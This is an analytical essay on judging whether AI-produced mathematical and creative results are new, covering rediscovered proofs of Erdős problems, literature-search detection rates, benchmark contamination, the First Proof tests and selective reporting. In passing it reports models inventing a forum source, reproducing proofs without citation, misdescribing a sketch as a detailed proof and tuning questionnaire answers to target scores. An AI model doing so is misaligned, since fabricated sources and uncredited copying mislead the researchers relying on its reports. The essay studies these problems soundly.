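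A simple random construction needs about n graphs. GPT-5 first produced a series of faulty arguments that this number could not be improved much, along with an invented answer attributed to an online forum. When the researchers objected, it produced a correct proof that at least ⌊n/2⌋ graphs are necessary. The researchers then showed, without the model, that this many are also enough.

The lower bound has a short proof. A group of points can be described by n variables, each equal to 1 if its point is in the group and 0 otherwise. For each graph, the number of lines inside the group, modulo 2, is a quadratic polynomial in these variables. The proof adds one linear polynomial that is zero when the group has an even number of members. By the classical Chevalley–Warning theorem, if the degrees of these polynomials add up to less than n, the number of groups for which they are all zero is even.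 The empty group is one, so there must be another, which has at least two points and contains an even number of lines in every graph. A choice of r graphs therefore fails whenever 2r + 1 is less than n.

Guruswami and Gopalan soon learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had posted the same tight bound online almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was exactly the same as Alon's, and they concluded that the model had apparently reproduced it without naming the source.

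The most likely explanation is that the model reproduced Alon's published proof, although a match alone does not establish this. The argument takes only a few lines once someone thinks of the Chevalley–Warning theorem, so two people could easily write the same proof. The false starts also look more like problem-solving than recitation, and one of them already used quadratic forms. But Alon's paper had been public for long enough to be in the training data. When someone later described the question to GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session and asked what it knew about the problem, the model named the paper and the theorem. This shows that the model could access the source, but not whether it did so through its weights or a web search.

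### What would show independence

The same collection contains a much better-documented case, a test Bubeck set up using a result about gradient descent, a method for minimising a function in repeated steps. The first version of a 2025 paper proved that the successive function values trace a convex curve for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how fast the function's slope can change. A revised version raised the limit to 1.75/L, the best possible value. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement. After about 17 minutes, it returned a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L.

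Bubeck checked the proof and found no web search in the reasoning trace. He also reports that the paper was too recent for GPT-5's training data, and that the model's proof differs substantially from the one in the revised version. This makes search and memory unlikely, so the model appears to have derived the proof itself. The result was not new to mathematics, since the stronger result was already public. Outsiders have to take Bubeck's word about the training data, and he works for the company that made the model.

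A log can show which pages a model opened but not what it memorized in training, and a remembered argument may come out step by step like a new one. Companies rarely publish their training data or full logs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, mentions abridged reasoning summaries for only three results from OpenAI's October 2026 collection of 719 mathematical manuscripts. Even a company's own staff may be unable to tell whether a model rediscovered a proof or copied it. When another DeepMind model solved a strengthened version of problem 75 with essentially the argument of a 1982 paper, Feng and colleagues had difficulty determining from the logs which it had done.

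Comparing dates can rule out that a model memorised a particular solution. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős as solved since August 2026, and gives June 2026 as the latest published training cutoff among the models it tested, so those models cannot have memorised the new solutions. Comparing dates does not rule out an older, forgotten solution, which was the problem in all the cases above except Bubeck's test.

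### What Tao's page counts

In the months after the October episode, Terence Tao started a community page that sorts AI contributions to the Erdős problems by the model's role and by what people know about earlier work. The page no longer receives updates, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* counted its entries in September:

| Category | Problems | What the category covers |
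|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | No significant human involvement, and no comparable earlier work identified |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | No significant human involvement, but comparable earlier work turned up afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | No significant human involvement, with comparable earlier work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
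| Literature search | 77 | AI help in finding earlier or related work |
| Formalization | 184 | Translation of a proof or result into a form that a computer can check |
| Rewriting | 9 | Help with exposition |
| Computation | 3 | Help with calculations |

The rows for standalone work and for work alongside literature are the most relevant to rediscovery. If no problem appears in both, they contain 81 problems, and for 24 of these (30%) someone later found comparable earlier work. That share is not an exact rate of rediscovery because, according to the survey, the page mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, its categories overlap, and contributors chose what to report.

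The number 57 can also fall, because a problem changes category when someone finds an earlier source. In the DeepMind project, Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine solutions as new. The team checked further, then consulted outside experts privately, and the count fell to five. Each time, the reason was earlier work in the literature, not a mathematical error. They call even the final classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

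In January 2026 Tao wrote that people had later found published solutions to most of the problems in the earlier AI results. By the end of June, the share shown on the page was much smaller. The models may have begun solving problems that nobody had solved before, which would fit their rapid improvement over those months. People may also have had less time to find the sources of recent solutions. The counts alone cannot separate these explanations.

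Feng and colleagues say that human results are very rarely redundant in this way. A plausible reason, they say, is that many of the AI solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had produced them. Mathematicians may have noticed the same things long ago and never bothered to publish. If so, some of the 57 have predecessors that no search can find.

### Why an empty search leaves doubt

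On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333. He wrote that, as far as he and his collaborator knew, this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved fully on its own before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that the answer followed from the 1977 paper that Aletheia had cited. Erdős had co-written that paper and published it before he posed the problem. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

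Erdős overlooked his own theorem, so other people can certainly miss it too. In First Proof, a test for which mathematicians supplied unpublished problems from their own work, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer overlooked a partial proof that had once been on his personal website and was still in a web archive. The answer can also predate the question. In 1947, Marshall Hall gave in passing an example that disproves problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later.

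Gupta and Pruthi measured how often automatic tools find a source that definitely exists. Alongside their expert study of AI research proposals, they had GPT-4o rewrite each of 480 language-processing papers as a proposal that disguised its origin, then tested several detectors on the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised the copy about 89% of the time when given the original paper.

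In practice, a checker must first find the original. In a common automatic procedure, a model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, ranks the results by relevance, and compares the closest ones with the proposal. This procedure caught 51.3% of the copies with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68.5% with GPT-4o. If the models recognised a retrieved original as reliably as one they received directly, the search found it in only about 58% of cases with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. So retrieval is the weak step, as Gupta and Pruthi conclude.

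OpenScholar, an academic search system with 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, each caught none of the 36 copies they were given. With a sample this small, a tool that catches 8% of copies on average would still miss all 36 about one time in twenty. Turnitin's failure is unsurprising, because it works mainly by matching text and the copies were paraphrases.

The test was easy in two respects. Every copy had a single source, whereas a real proposal may mix several. The 480 papers also came from earlier searches of Semantic Scholar, so this search engine could find every paper in the sample. However, the figures are from 2025 and the models from 2024. Newer models probably search better, as GPT-5's ten finds suggest, but a detection rate cannot be calculated from those finds because nobody knows how many solutions GPT-5 missed.

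The earlier calculation for a specialist who finds no source works for these tools too. Let p be the probability that a source exists before anyone looks, and d the probability that the search finds an existing source. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that a source exists although the search found nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p, the probability that a result was already published, is 50% before a search, then a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 33% (0.2435/0.7435) at a detection rate of 51.3%, and to about 24% at a rate of 68.5%. OpenScholar and Turnitin had an observed detection rate of zero, so a search with either leaves the probability at 50%. If a tool sometimes raises false alarms, the probability after a search that finds nothing is slightly higher than the formula gives.

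The starting value of p matters as much as the detection rate. For minor Erdős problems, 50% is plausible, since four of the nine solutions that first looked new to the DeepMind team turned out not to be new after a closer look at the literature. For a famous problem, p is lower because many specialists have worked on it and would have noticed a published solution. If p is 5%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 2.5% or 1.6% at the same two detection rates. This is a good reason to give more weight to results on well-studied questions, such as the 68 that Adamczewski and Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty, than to a larger number of results on obscure ones.

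### Searching well and saying so

A simple precaution is to open a fresh session, state the result and ask the model for sources instead of a proof. The question that led GPT-5 Pro to Alon's paper did not include his name or the answer, so it would probably have worked just as well before the researchers got excited. Running the same tool again adds little, because a paper missing from its database will still be missing. Changing the search helps more, by looking for more general theorems that include the result as a special case, or by asking in the vocabulary of a neighbouring field or in another language. Finding the earlier results for Problems 515 and 1043 would have required this kind of search.

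Specialists should then review the result before the public sees it. For the DeepMind team, this work took longer than any other part of the project, including the check for mathematical errors, and it reduced the number of new solutions from nine to five. A proof checker such as Lean cannot replace it, because Lean only verifies that a proof establishes a statement and would also accept a proof published in 1977.

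Researchers also need to record the date of the search, the tools and databases used, the wording of the queries, the people consulted, and the closest earlier results. Bloom, Tao and others have begun to post their failed searches on the problem site. Sawhney and Sellke call such a post a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain a solution. The post is weak evidence for the reasons above, but unlike an announcement that only calls a result new, it shows others what has been tried, so they can repeat the search with better tools.

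The most that people can honestly claim about a result they have found is that it is new as far as they know. Barreto used nearly those words about problem 333 and was found to be wrong by the afternoon, so the claim is only as reliable as the search behind it. When Tao announced the solution to problem 728 in January 2026, he also wrote "to the best of our knowledge", but added that people had located similar results with similar proofs. Readers could therefore tell that someone had searched the literature and roughly how close the known results came.

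## Tests whose answers were in the training data

Guruswami and Gopalan could not tell whether GPT-5 had derived its proof or remembered Alon's. The same problem applies to every item on a test given to a language model. If the items, good answers to them or the scoring guide were in the training data, a high score may reflect only memory. Such contamination spoils a test even if nobody claims that the answers are historically new, and a literature search cannot fix it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that "smoking guns" are rare because most training data is secret.

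Researchers look for indirect signs that a model was trained on test data. *Task Contamination* (2023) asked models of the GPT-3 family to write out examples from well-known test collections. From an early version onwards, the models could do this for every collection that existed before their training data was gathered. The paper did not require exact matches, so a capable model may have made up some of the examples. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a later report that found contamination of between 1% and 45% across widely used benchmarks.

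Rewording test questions shows how much a model's score depends on their exact wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gave six models questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, in the original wording and in less direct versions. Most models did worse the further the wording was from the original, and in law and ethics the average drop was 20 percentage points. Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone.

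*Hubble* (2025) offers cleaner evidence, because its researchers trained their own models and deliberately put test items into the training data of some of them. The items of one test, WinoGrande, come in nearly identical pairs with different answers, and training on one item of a pair did not improve a model's performance on the other. On ELLie, a test about sentences with omitted words, however, clean models scored close to zero, while contaminated models scored above 50% even on items that the researchers had never inserted, presumably because they had learned what kind of answer the test requires. New items therefore prevent a model from relying on remembered answers, but it may still benefit from having seen other items of the same type.

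It is hard to say how different a test item must be from the training data to count as new. *Deflating Deflationism* doubts that anyone can set a threshold, and adds that earlier exposure and familiar wording affect people's test results too. Comparisons between models and people should at least apply the same threshold to both.

### The standard creativity tests

Some of the best-known claims about machine creativity came from tests that psychologists had designed for people. In the Alternative Uses Task, which dates from around 1960, test-takers list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. Scorers count the uses (fluency) and the categories they fall into (flexibility), and sometimes score the amount of detail. They judge originality by checking how rare an answer is among all the participants' answers, having raters score it, or running software trained on earlier ratings. The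 Torrance tests contain similar verbal tasks, as well as drawings to complete. Scorers convert the results to percentiles by comparing them with those of a large sample of people.

In 2023 Erik Guzik and colleagues at the University of Montana reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 1% for originality on the verbal Torrance tasks. Guzik argued that the model could not have looked up the test because the test is proprietary. That makes an exact copy in the training data less likely, but the tests are decades old, and researchers and teachers have published many similar tasks with sample answers. Interpreting the percentiles also assumes that the test-taker thinks of uses on the spot. A model that has read many lists of uses for bricks or cardboard boxes gets the same credit for remembering a use as a person gets for inventing one.

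*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common psychological questionnaires. The models recalled items accurately, applied the scoring schemes, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. None of the four questionnaires measures creativity, but the Alternative Uses Task, which does, is at least as public.

A prompt can also supply part of what the test is meant to measure. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) took its sixteen objects from earlier studies, and its prompt defined creative ideas as ones that "strike people as clever, unusual, interesting, uncommon, humorous, innovative, or different". This definition is close to a scoring guide. Giving it to a model is fair if the human participants get it too, but the score is then weaker evidence of what the model would produce without it.

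Even with familiar objects and this help, only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers, though the models did beat the average person. Contamination, if it occurred, therefore produced few exceptional answers, but it could still explain the models' lead over the average person.

Inventing new objects for each study is an easy control. The objects need to be quite unlike the old ones, because most uses for a brick also work for a paving stone. Researchers also need to test human participants on the same new objects, since published norms only cover the old ones.

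### Counting overlap with the web

Another approach is to keep the test and check the output for copied text. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), Lu and colleagues measure how much of a text could be pieced together from passages on the web. Their program, DJ Search, looks for runs of words that appear on the web verbatim or nearly so. For a chosen minimum length L, it marks every word that belongs to a matching run of at least L words. The share of words left unmarked is the text's "L-uniqueness". The text's Creativity Index is the area under the curve of L-uniqueness over a range of values of L.

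Suppose a ten-word sentence consists of a six-word run from one web page and a four-word run from another. At L = 4 both runs count, so the uniqueness is 0. At L = 5 and L = 6 only the longer run counts, so four of the ten words are unmarked and the uniqueness is 0.4 at each length. At L = 7 neither run counts, and the uniqueness is 1. The sum over these four lengths is 1.8 out of a possible 4.

Lu and colleagues found that professional writers scored on average 66.2% higher on the index than the models of the time. Tuning on human ratings lowered a model's score by 30.1% on average. In one example, they gave ChatGPT the title of a paper by the literary scholar Michele Elam and asked it for an abstract. Its abstract matched far more web text than hers did.

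The index is good evidence of original phrasing but weak evidence of original ideas, because it doesn't detect paraphrases. The Semantic Resonance proposal, which renamed a weighted adjacency matrix, would probably have scored well. Stock phrases also lower the index even when the idea is new, and the web only approximates the training data.

Low overlap is also a poor guide to what skilled readers value. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared n-gram novelty, which measures how rarely runs of n words occur in existing text, with 8,618 annotations by expert writers, who judged whether expressions in human and AI text were novel, made sense and suited their context. N-gram novelty was positively related to the experts' judgements of creativity, but about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative. In text by open-source models, though not in human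 text, expressions with higher n-gram novelty also tended to suit their context less well. A model could therefore raise its Creativity Index by writing worse, so low overlap should count only as evidence against copying.

### Ten proofs under lock and key

Researchers can rule out leaked answers by keeping the answers secret until the test is over. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *First Proof* with ten questions from their unpublished research. They put the questions online with encrypted answers on 5 February 2026 and released the answers on 13 February. Each answer was a proof of roughly five pages or less that, as far as the team knew, had never appeared online or in a talk. Models were allowed to search the web because the answers should not have been there.

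The team had tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, and used only those for which the models found no earlier answer. Both companies keep such chats for some days, so they briefly held the questions, though not the human answers. The screening missed the sketch on Hairer's old web page. GPT-5.2 Pro's answer to his question quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.

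In the First Proof team's own tests, the models got only questions 9 and 10 right, and both had close predecessors. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, writes that a proof nearly identical to the one for question 9 already existed. According to Joe Kileel, who set that question, it extends a theorem he published in 2024 from the third-order to the fourth-order case, and the model's argument differed from his own. For question 10, the model's method was faster than that of Tammy Kolda, who set the question, and included an insight she had missed. When she searched for the main idea, she found it in an older paper that the model had not cited.

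The companies did better with their own systems. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report correct solutions to questions 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. They e-mailed these to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, which shows that Aletheia had not seen the official answers. Nobody altered the outputs, but the researchers chose the better of two runs for each question. Seven experts reviewed the solution to question 8. Five accepted it, and the other two thought a step needed more detail but did not claim to have found an error. Question 7 had been an open problem in a 2023 book by Shmuel Weinberger, so it was more than a routine lemma.

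OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as probably correct. OpenAI first included question 2 but withdrew it after the official commentary came out. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand proofs after expert feedback, and picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI says the process was less clean than a proper evaluation. Such suggestions put hints in the prompt, which can happen even when the official answer is withheld.

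Together, the two companies' lists cover eight of the ten questions. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that public efforts managed three, and suggests that unreleased models, better software around them or undisclosed human help could explain the gap.

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves to remove that doubt. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four publicly available systems on ten new problems, judged by 30 expert referees who did not know which system had written which solution. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. The third batch followed in October with five systems, and First Proof (2026) published the results.

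| Batch | Who ran the systems | Longest human proof | Best single system | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The participants | About 5 pages | 6 of 10, one disputed | Up to 8 |
| June 2026 | The organisers | 8 pages | 6 of 10 | 7 |
| October 2026 | The organisers | 12 pages | 9 of 10 | 10 |

The best system in the second and third batches was ProofCouncil, an academic program that has several models work on a problem and check each other. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved 7 of 10 in October. Each batch had different problems, so the table does not measure progress at a fixed difficulty. It does show that by October 2026 publicly available systems could prove most of a set of research lemmas whose proofs the authors had kept private. Because the proofs were private, the results were new to the model, which could not be established for the Erdős rediscoveries.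 The person who set each problem had already solved it, so the results were not historically new, but a model's proof can still be new if it takes a different route.

### Why the method can leak when the answer can't

A proof usually applies some technique to a particular statement. Keeping the proof private or choosing an unsolved problem ensures that the training data do not contain the finished proof. But the data may still contain the technique, in a paper on a related problem, and sometimes the technique is most of what the proof requires.

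Problem 2 in First Proof's second batch is the best example. Richard Schwartz, who wrote it, had recently proved an old conjecture that a smooth paper Möbius band, a strip joined to itself with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The problem asked for the same bound for a band made of flat triangles that may stretch and shrink. He worded it so that a model could not simply cite his theorem, but would have to find its own proof or understand his and adapt it to the new setting.

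Three of the four systems translated Schwartz's earlier proof. Two of them even reused the labels T, B, D and H from his paper without citing it, which Abouzaid and colleagues note would count as plagiarism from a human author. Schwartz had estimated beforehand that a good graduate student who knew the proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Translating the proof took real mathematical work, and the result had not been published, so the systems did more than restate existing work. But the central idea was Schwartz's, and this can't be seen from a score that only records "solved".

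Problem 5 asks whether a heat equation with random noise and an infinitely sharp extra force can have more than one stable long-run distribution. ProofCouncil proved that it cannot, by a different route from the human proof, and established a stronger intermediate result along the way. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Both proofs rely on a published tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, but they use it in different ways.

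Problems that resembled published results tended to be easiest for the models. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that the problems the models didn't solve seemed further from the literature in subject or in the ideas of the proof. Specialists can therefore judge a solution well by comparing its argument with the nearest published proof, as the referees did in this test.

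A model's solution to an open problem may also rely on a method from its training data, even one that was never published. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. The company denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

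### Later questions and older models

Secret problems are scarce because a mathematician produces only a few suitable ones a year. An easier control is to use questions that appeared after the model's training cutoff. RealMath, a benchmark that Abouzaid and colleagues describe in their first paper, turns results from newly posted papers into questions with short answers that a computer can grade. Its makers can replace the questions when newer models have trained on them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead collects conjectures that mathematicians have posed, which avoids questions that a language model made up from an abstract.

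Dates can also reveal contamination in older tests. *Illusion or Algorithm?* cites the finding that models do surprisingly better on test sets released before their training data were gathered, though part of that difference could be because newer tests are harder. A result published after the training data were gathered may still appear in them if it circulated earlier in a talk, a thesis or a draft.

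Telling a modern model to forget does not work well. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) quotes prompts that tell the model that its memory ends on a given date and that it must assume it never learned anything later. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially if that knowledge bears on the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model given such a prompt and asked to forecast a company's fortunes in 2020 may produce a forecast that doesn't mention the pandemic but is still influenced by it.

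Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Its developers used conventional software to transcribe the scanned pages, because modern AI transcription can introduce present-day facts.

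*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM and a check for leaks of later text into the training data. The researchers compiled 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and tested whether each historical model could recall them. A right answer about an event after the model's cutoff date suggests a leak. The researchers also measured how improbable text about each event was under the model. The improbability rose around the cutoff dates and stayed higher afterwards, as expected if the training text mostly lacked the later events. The check favours famous events because a modern model helped to choose the events and scored the answers. A leaked scientific idea would also be harder to spot than a leaked date.

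This test checks only for leakage, so it doesn't show whether a historical model can reach a later discovery. Suppose a model with a cutoff in 1900 worked out special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. If the leak checks were sound, this would be a documented independent rediscovery, which is very hard to obtain with a modern model. The experimenters would have to publish every prompt, since they know the answer and could unintentionally steer the model towards it. A failure would be much less informative, because models of this size are weak by current standards and far less text survives from before 1930 than developers now use.

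### Tasks with a known training set

Researchers can know exactly what is in the training data if they invent the task and write the data themselves. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, using a set of small tasks designed as simplified versions of creative work. Some tasks require the model to find new connections in an abstract network of facts, as in wordplay or analogy, and others require it to construct new patterns that obey a rule, as in designing a mathematical problem.

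In one of the network tasks, the training examples name two siblings followed by their parent. The model must produce further examples that are correct but absent from its training data. A computer can check both conditions exactly, so scoring requires no raters or literature search.

To write a valid example, the model should choose the parent first, although the parent comes last in the text. With ordinary next-token training, the model can learn the easier task of inferring the parent from the two preceding siblings. It then learns less about how to choose siblings that belong together. Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of learning "myopic" and found that models trained this way memorise too much. Two methods that train a model on several tokens at once produced more varied and original output.

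The researchers also compared two ways of adding randomness. Temperature sampling, the usual method, makes the choice of each output token more random. Their alternative, seed-conditioning, adds random noise to the input. Surprisingly, seed-conditioning matched temperature sampling and beat it under some conditions.

These results support part of the popular view, because they identify a reason why the standard training method favours repetition. But they concern how often a model produces something original, not whether it can. A single correct sibling pair that is missing from the training set is new to the model, but the novelty is very small, since the researchers fixed the rule in advance and the model only had to find another case of it.

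## Selected outputs and unreported failures

A model can answer the same prompt thousands of times at little cost, but readers usually see only a few of the answers. Researchers may generate a large pool of outputs and show judges only the best. People who try a model on an open problem tend to report successes but not failures. In either case, the published work looks better than what the model usually produces.

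### The best seven of 200

Reviewers in Si and colleagues' blind study rated AI research proposals as more novel than human ones, but the AI proposals had already been selected over many others. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 seed ideas on each of seven topics, expecting only a small fraction to be good. The prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and included an instruction to avoid repeating them, but the model still mostly repeated itself. After a program removed ideas that were too similar to earlier ones, about 200 of each 4,000 remained.

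The same model then ranked the remaining ideas in a five-round tournament. In each round it compared pairs of proposals with similar records and gave a point to the one it judged better. Since half of the unbeaten proposals lose in each round, about six out of 200 finish with five wins. The study used the top 4 to 11 proposals per topic, seven on average.

Each human writer submitted one idea. In a survey afterwards, the writers placed it, on average, in the top 43% of their own past ideas. If a writer's ideas follow a normal distribution, that is only about 0.18 standard deviations above the mean. The figure understates how selective the writers were, because they were asked to compare the idea only with ideas they had worked on, and people drop many ideas before working on them.

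Si and colleagues don't estimate how much of the AI lead came from selection, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that reviewers' novelty scores for all 200 ideas would follow a normal distribution. With a perfect ranking, the top seven would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the pool's mean. With an imperfect ranking, the expected gain is

2.2 × r × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the novelty scores and r is the correlation between the ranking and those scores, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one.

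When the reviews of each idea are averaged, the mean novelty score is 5.62 for the AI ideas and 4.86 for the human ideas. The gap of 0.76 points is about 0.57 standard deviations if σ in the pool was the same as among the reviewed ideas (about 1.33 points). Selection alone would produce this gap if r were about 0.26 (0.57/2.2). In that case, reviewers would have found the average idea in the pool no more novel than the average human idea.

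A correlation of 0.26 is modest, and it isn't clear that the ranker reached it. The researchers tested the ranker on pairs of 2024 ICLR submissions rewritten as proposals, one accepted and one rejected, and it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. They also tested whether it could distinguish the quarter of the study's own ideas that reviewers scored highest overall from the quarter they scored lowest. It was right 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

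These percentages can be converted into approximate correlations, again assuming normal distributions:

| Basis for the correlation | r | Expected gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| 53.3% agreement with the study's reviewers | 0.07 | 0.2 points |
| Value that would explain the whole gap | 0.26 | 0.76 points |
| 71.4% accuracy on conference papers | about 0.45 | 1.3 points |

So selection may account for about a quarter of the AI lead or for more than all of it. The 71.4% may be too high, because the conference decisions were public before the model's release and some may have been in its training data. The 53.3% is imprecise. All the percentages that Si and colleagues report for automatic evaluators on this test are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that the test had about 60 ideas. If so, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 66%, which includes the roughly 63% that a ranker with a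 correlation of 0.26 would score. The test was also hard for this ranker, because many of the AI ideas in it came from the top of its own ranking and so differed little by its measure. Both tests concern overall quality, but the calculation needs the correlation with novelty.

Si picked 49 proposals by hand from the same pool, and 17 of them were also among the ranker's 49. Two random selections would share about two. If Si chose without looking at the ranking, then the ranker was picking up something that at least one expert valued. His selection also got a higher overall score than the automatic one. Since both selections came from the same pool, a reviewer's score reflects the selector as well as the model.

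None of this makes the comparison unfair to people if the claim is about a whole system, since such a system can generate thousands of ideas and rank them automatically, and a researcher with ten days can't. But the result doesn't show that a typical idea from the model looks more novel than a typical human one. To show that, the reviewers would also have needed to score proposals drawn at random from the 200.

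### Random poems and chosen ones

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, included a random draw of outputs. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, so their percentages don't apply to current models, but the design would work with any model.

In the first of two experiments, 30 people without training wrote short poems from two given opening lines, and the researchers randomly selected 20 to compare with poems by GPT-2. They required GPT-2's poems to have some poetic feature, such as rhyme or repetition, then chose which of those to use. Judges shown one human poem and one GPT-2 poem identified the human one 50.2% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This result compares what the researchers considered GPT-2's best poems with a random sample of amateur work.

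The second experiment tested the effect of that choice. GPT-2 received the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse and produced several continuations of each. The researchers agreed on the best continuation to show one group of judges and drew one at random from the same outputs for another group. Each judge saw ten pairs and could earn money for a correct identification. A separate group of 384 people said which poem in each pair they preferred.

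| GPT-2 poems | Judges identified the human poem | Readers preferred the human poem |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Best, chosen by the researchers | 53.7% | 62.3% |

Selection removed most of the judges' advantage over guessing. In this experiment, the claim in the paper's subtitle of "evidence that people cannot differentiate" the two kinds of poetry applied only to the chosen poems. Even there the evidence is weak, because the difference between the judges' 53.7% accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the data are compatible with accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 58%. Selection had less effect on readers' preferences, which still clearly favored the professional poems.

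Few later studies of AI poetry measure this effect, though some acknowledge it. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) tested Czech readers on poems by GPT-4.5 and notes that more work on prompts, selection and editing could have improved the results substantially. Two studies of poetry by the same model can therefore disagree simply because one team selected its poems more strictly.

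### Failures that nobody posts

Selection across studies is harder to see, because it can happen without any researcher doing anything wrong. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon in January that someone who applies a model to an open problem and gets nowhere has little reason to say so, and that if they do, the post is unlikely to spread. In April he described the results so far as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

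Such reporting can make a model seem to improve when only the number of users has grown. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems people try. If people try 600 problems one month and 6,000 the next, announced solutions rise from about six to about 60, although the model is the same. A similar effect may have contributed to the rise in solved Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues mention a sharp increase in attention to Bloom's site after the October 2025 announcements, followed by further progress with AI. The models also improved during this period, so a count of solutions doesn't separate the two causes.

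Surveys of published results also miss unreported failures. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects papers that claim to settle open problems with the help of AI, and presents its list as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of solved problems. One entry credits five models from three companies with disproving a 1979 conjecture. The list doesn't show which of the five would have succeeded alone, or how many other conjectures they failed on.

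The announced problems are also not typical of open problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's observation that problems solved with more AI involvement tend to have simpler solutions. He attributes this partly to selection, since people can cheaply run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems, and the ones it solves are mostly easy.

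The remedy is to choose a list of problems in advance and report the result for each. In his January post, Tao praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for keeping a public log of both failures and successes on open problems. He used the log to estimate that the true success rate on Erdős problems was only "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open at the time, that still meant a fair number of real solutions.

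### From 700 problems to four

The DeepMind team that ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open also published what happened to the failures. Aletheia includes a checker, itself a language model, that reads each proposed proof. It passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, cut these quickly to 27 for the domain experts to examine closely. The final counts were:

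| Answers remaining | Number | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Passed by Aletheia's checker | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| New as far as anyone knew in February 2026 | 4 | 0.6% |

The team graded 200 of the 212 answers as right or wrong and found the other 12 too ambiguous to grade. Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though the checker had passed them. Another 50 were technically correct but interpreted the problem in a way that missed its point and often made it trivial. The last row shows four new solutions, down from five in an earlier version of the paper, because the solution to problem 935 also turned out to have a predecessor after that version was published.

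A company could take several true but very different headlines from this table. It could say that mathematicians found 63 of 200 graded answers correct (31.5%), that its agent resolved 13 problems from a list of open ones, or that the agent found new solutions to 0.6% of the problems on that list. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature and because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

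Nobody graded the 488 answers that the checker rejected, and some of them may have been correct. The 0.6% therefore measures the agent and its checker together, and may understate how many good proofs the underlying model wrote.

Feng and colleagues also disclose that they replaced one of Aletheia's answers. Five mathematicians graded its first answer to problem 1051, the most interesting of the four, and one thought a step wasn't rigorous enough. When the five couldn't agree, the team used the answer from another run. This matters little for the claim that a model solved the problem, but it would distort a success rate if researchers often did it without reporting it.

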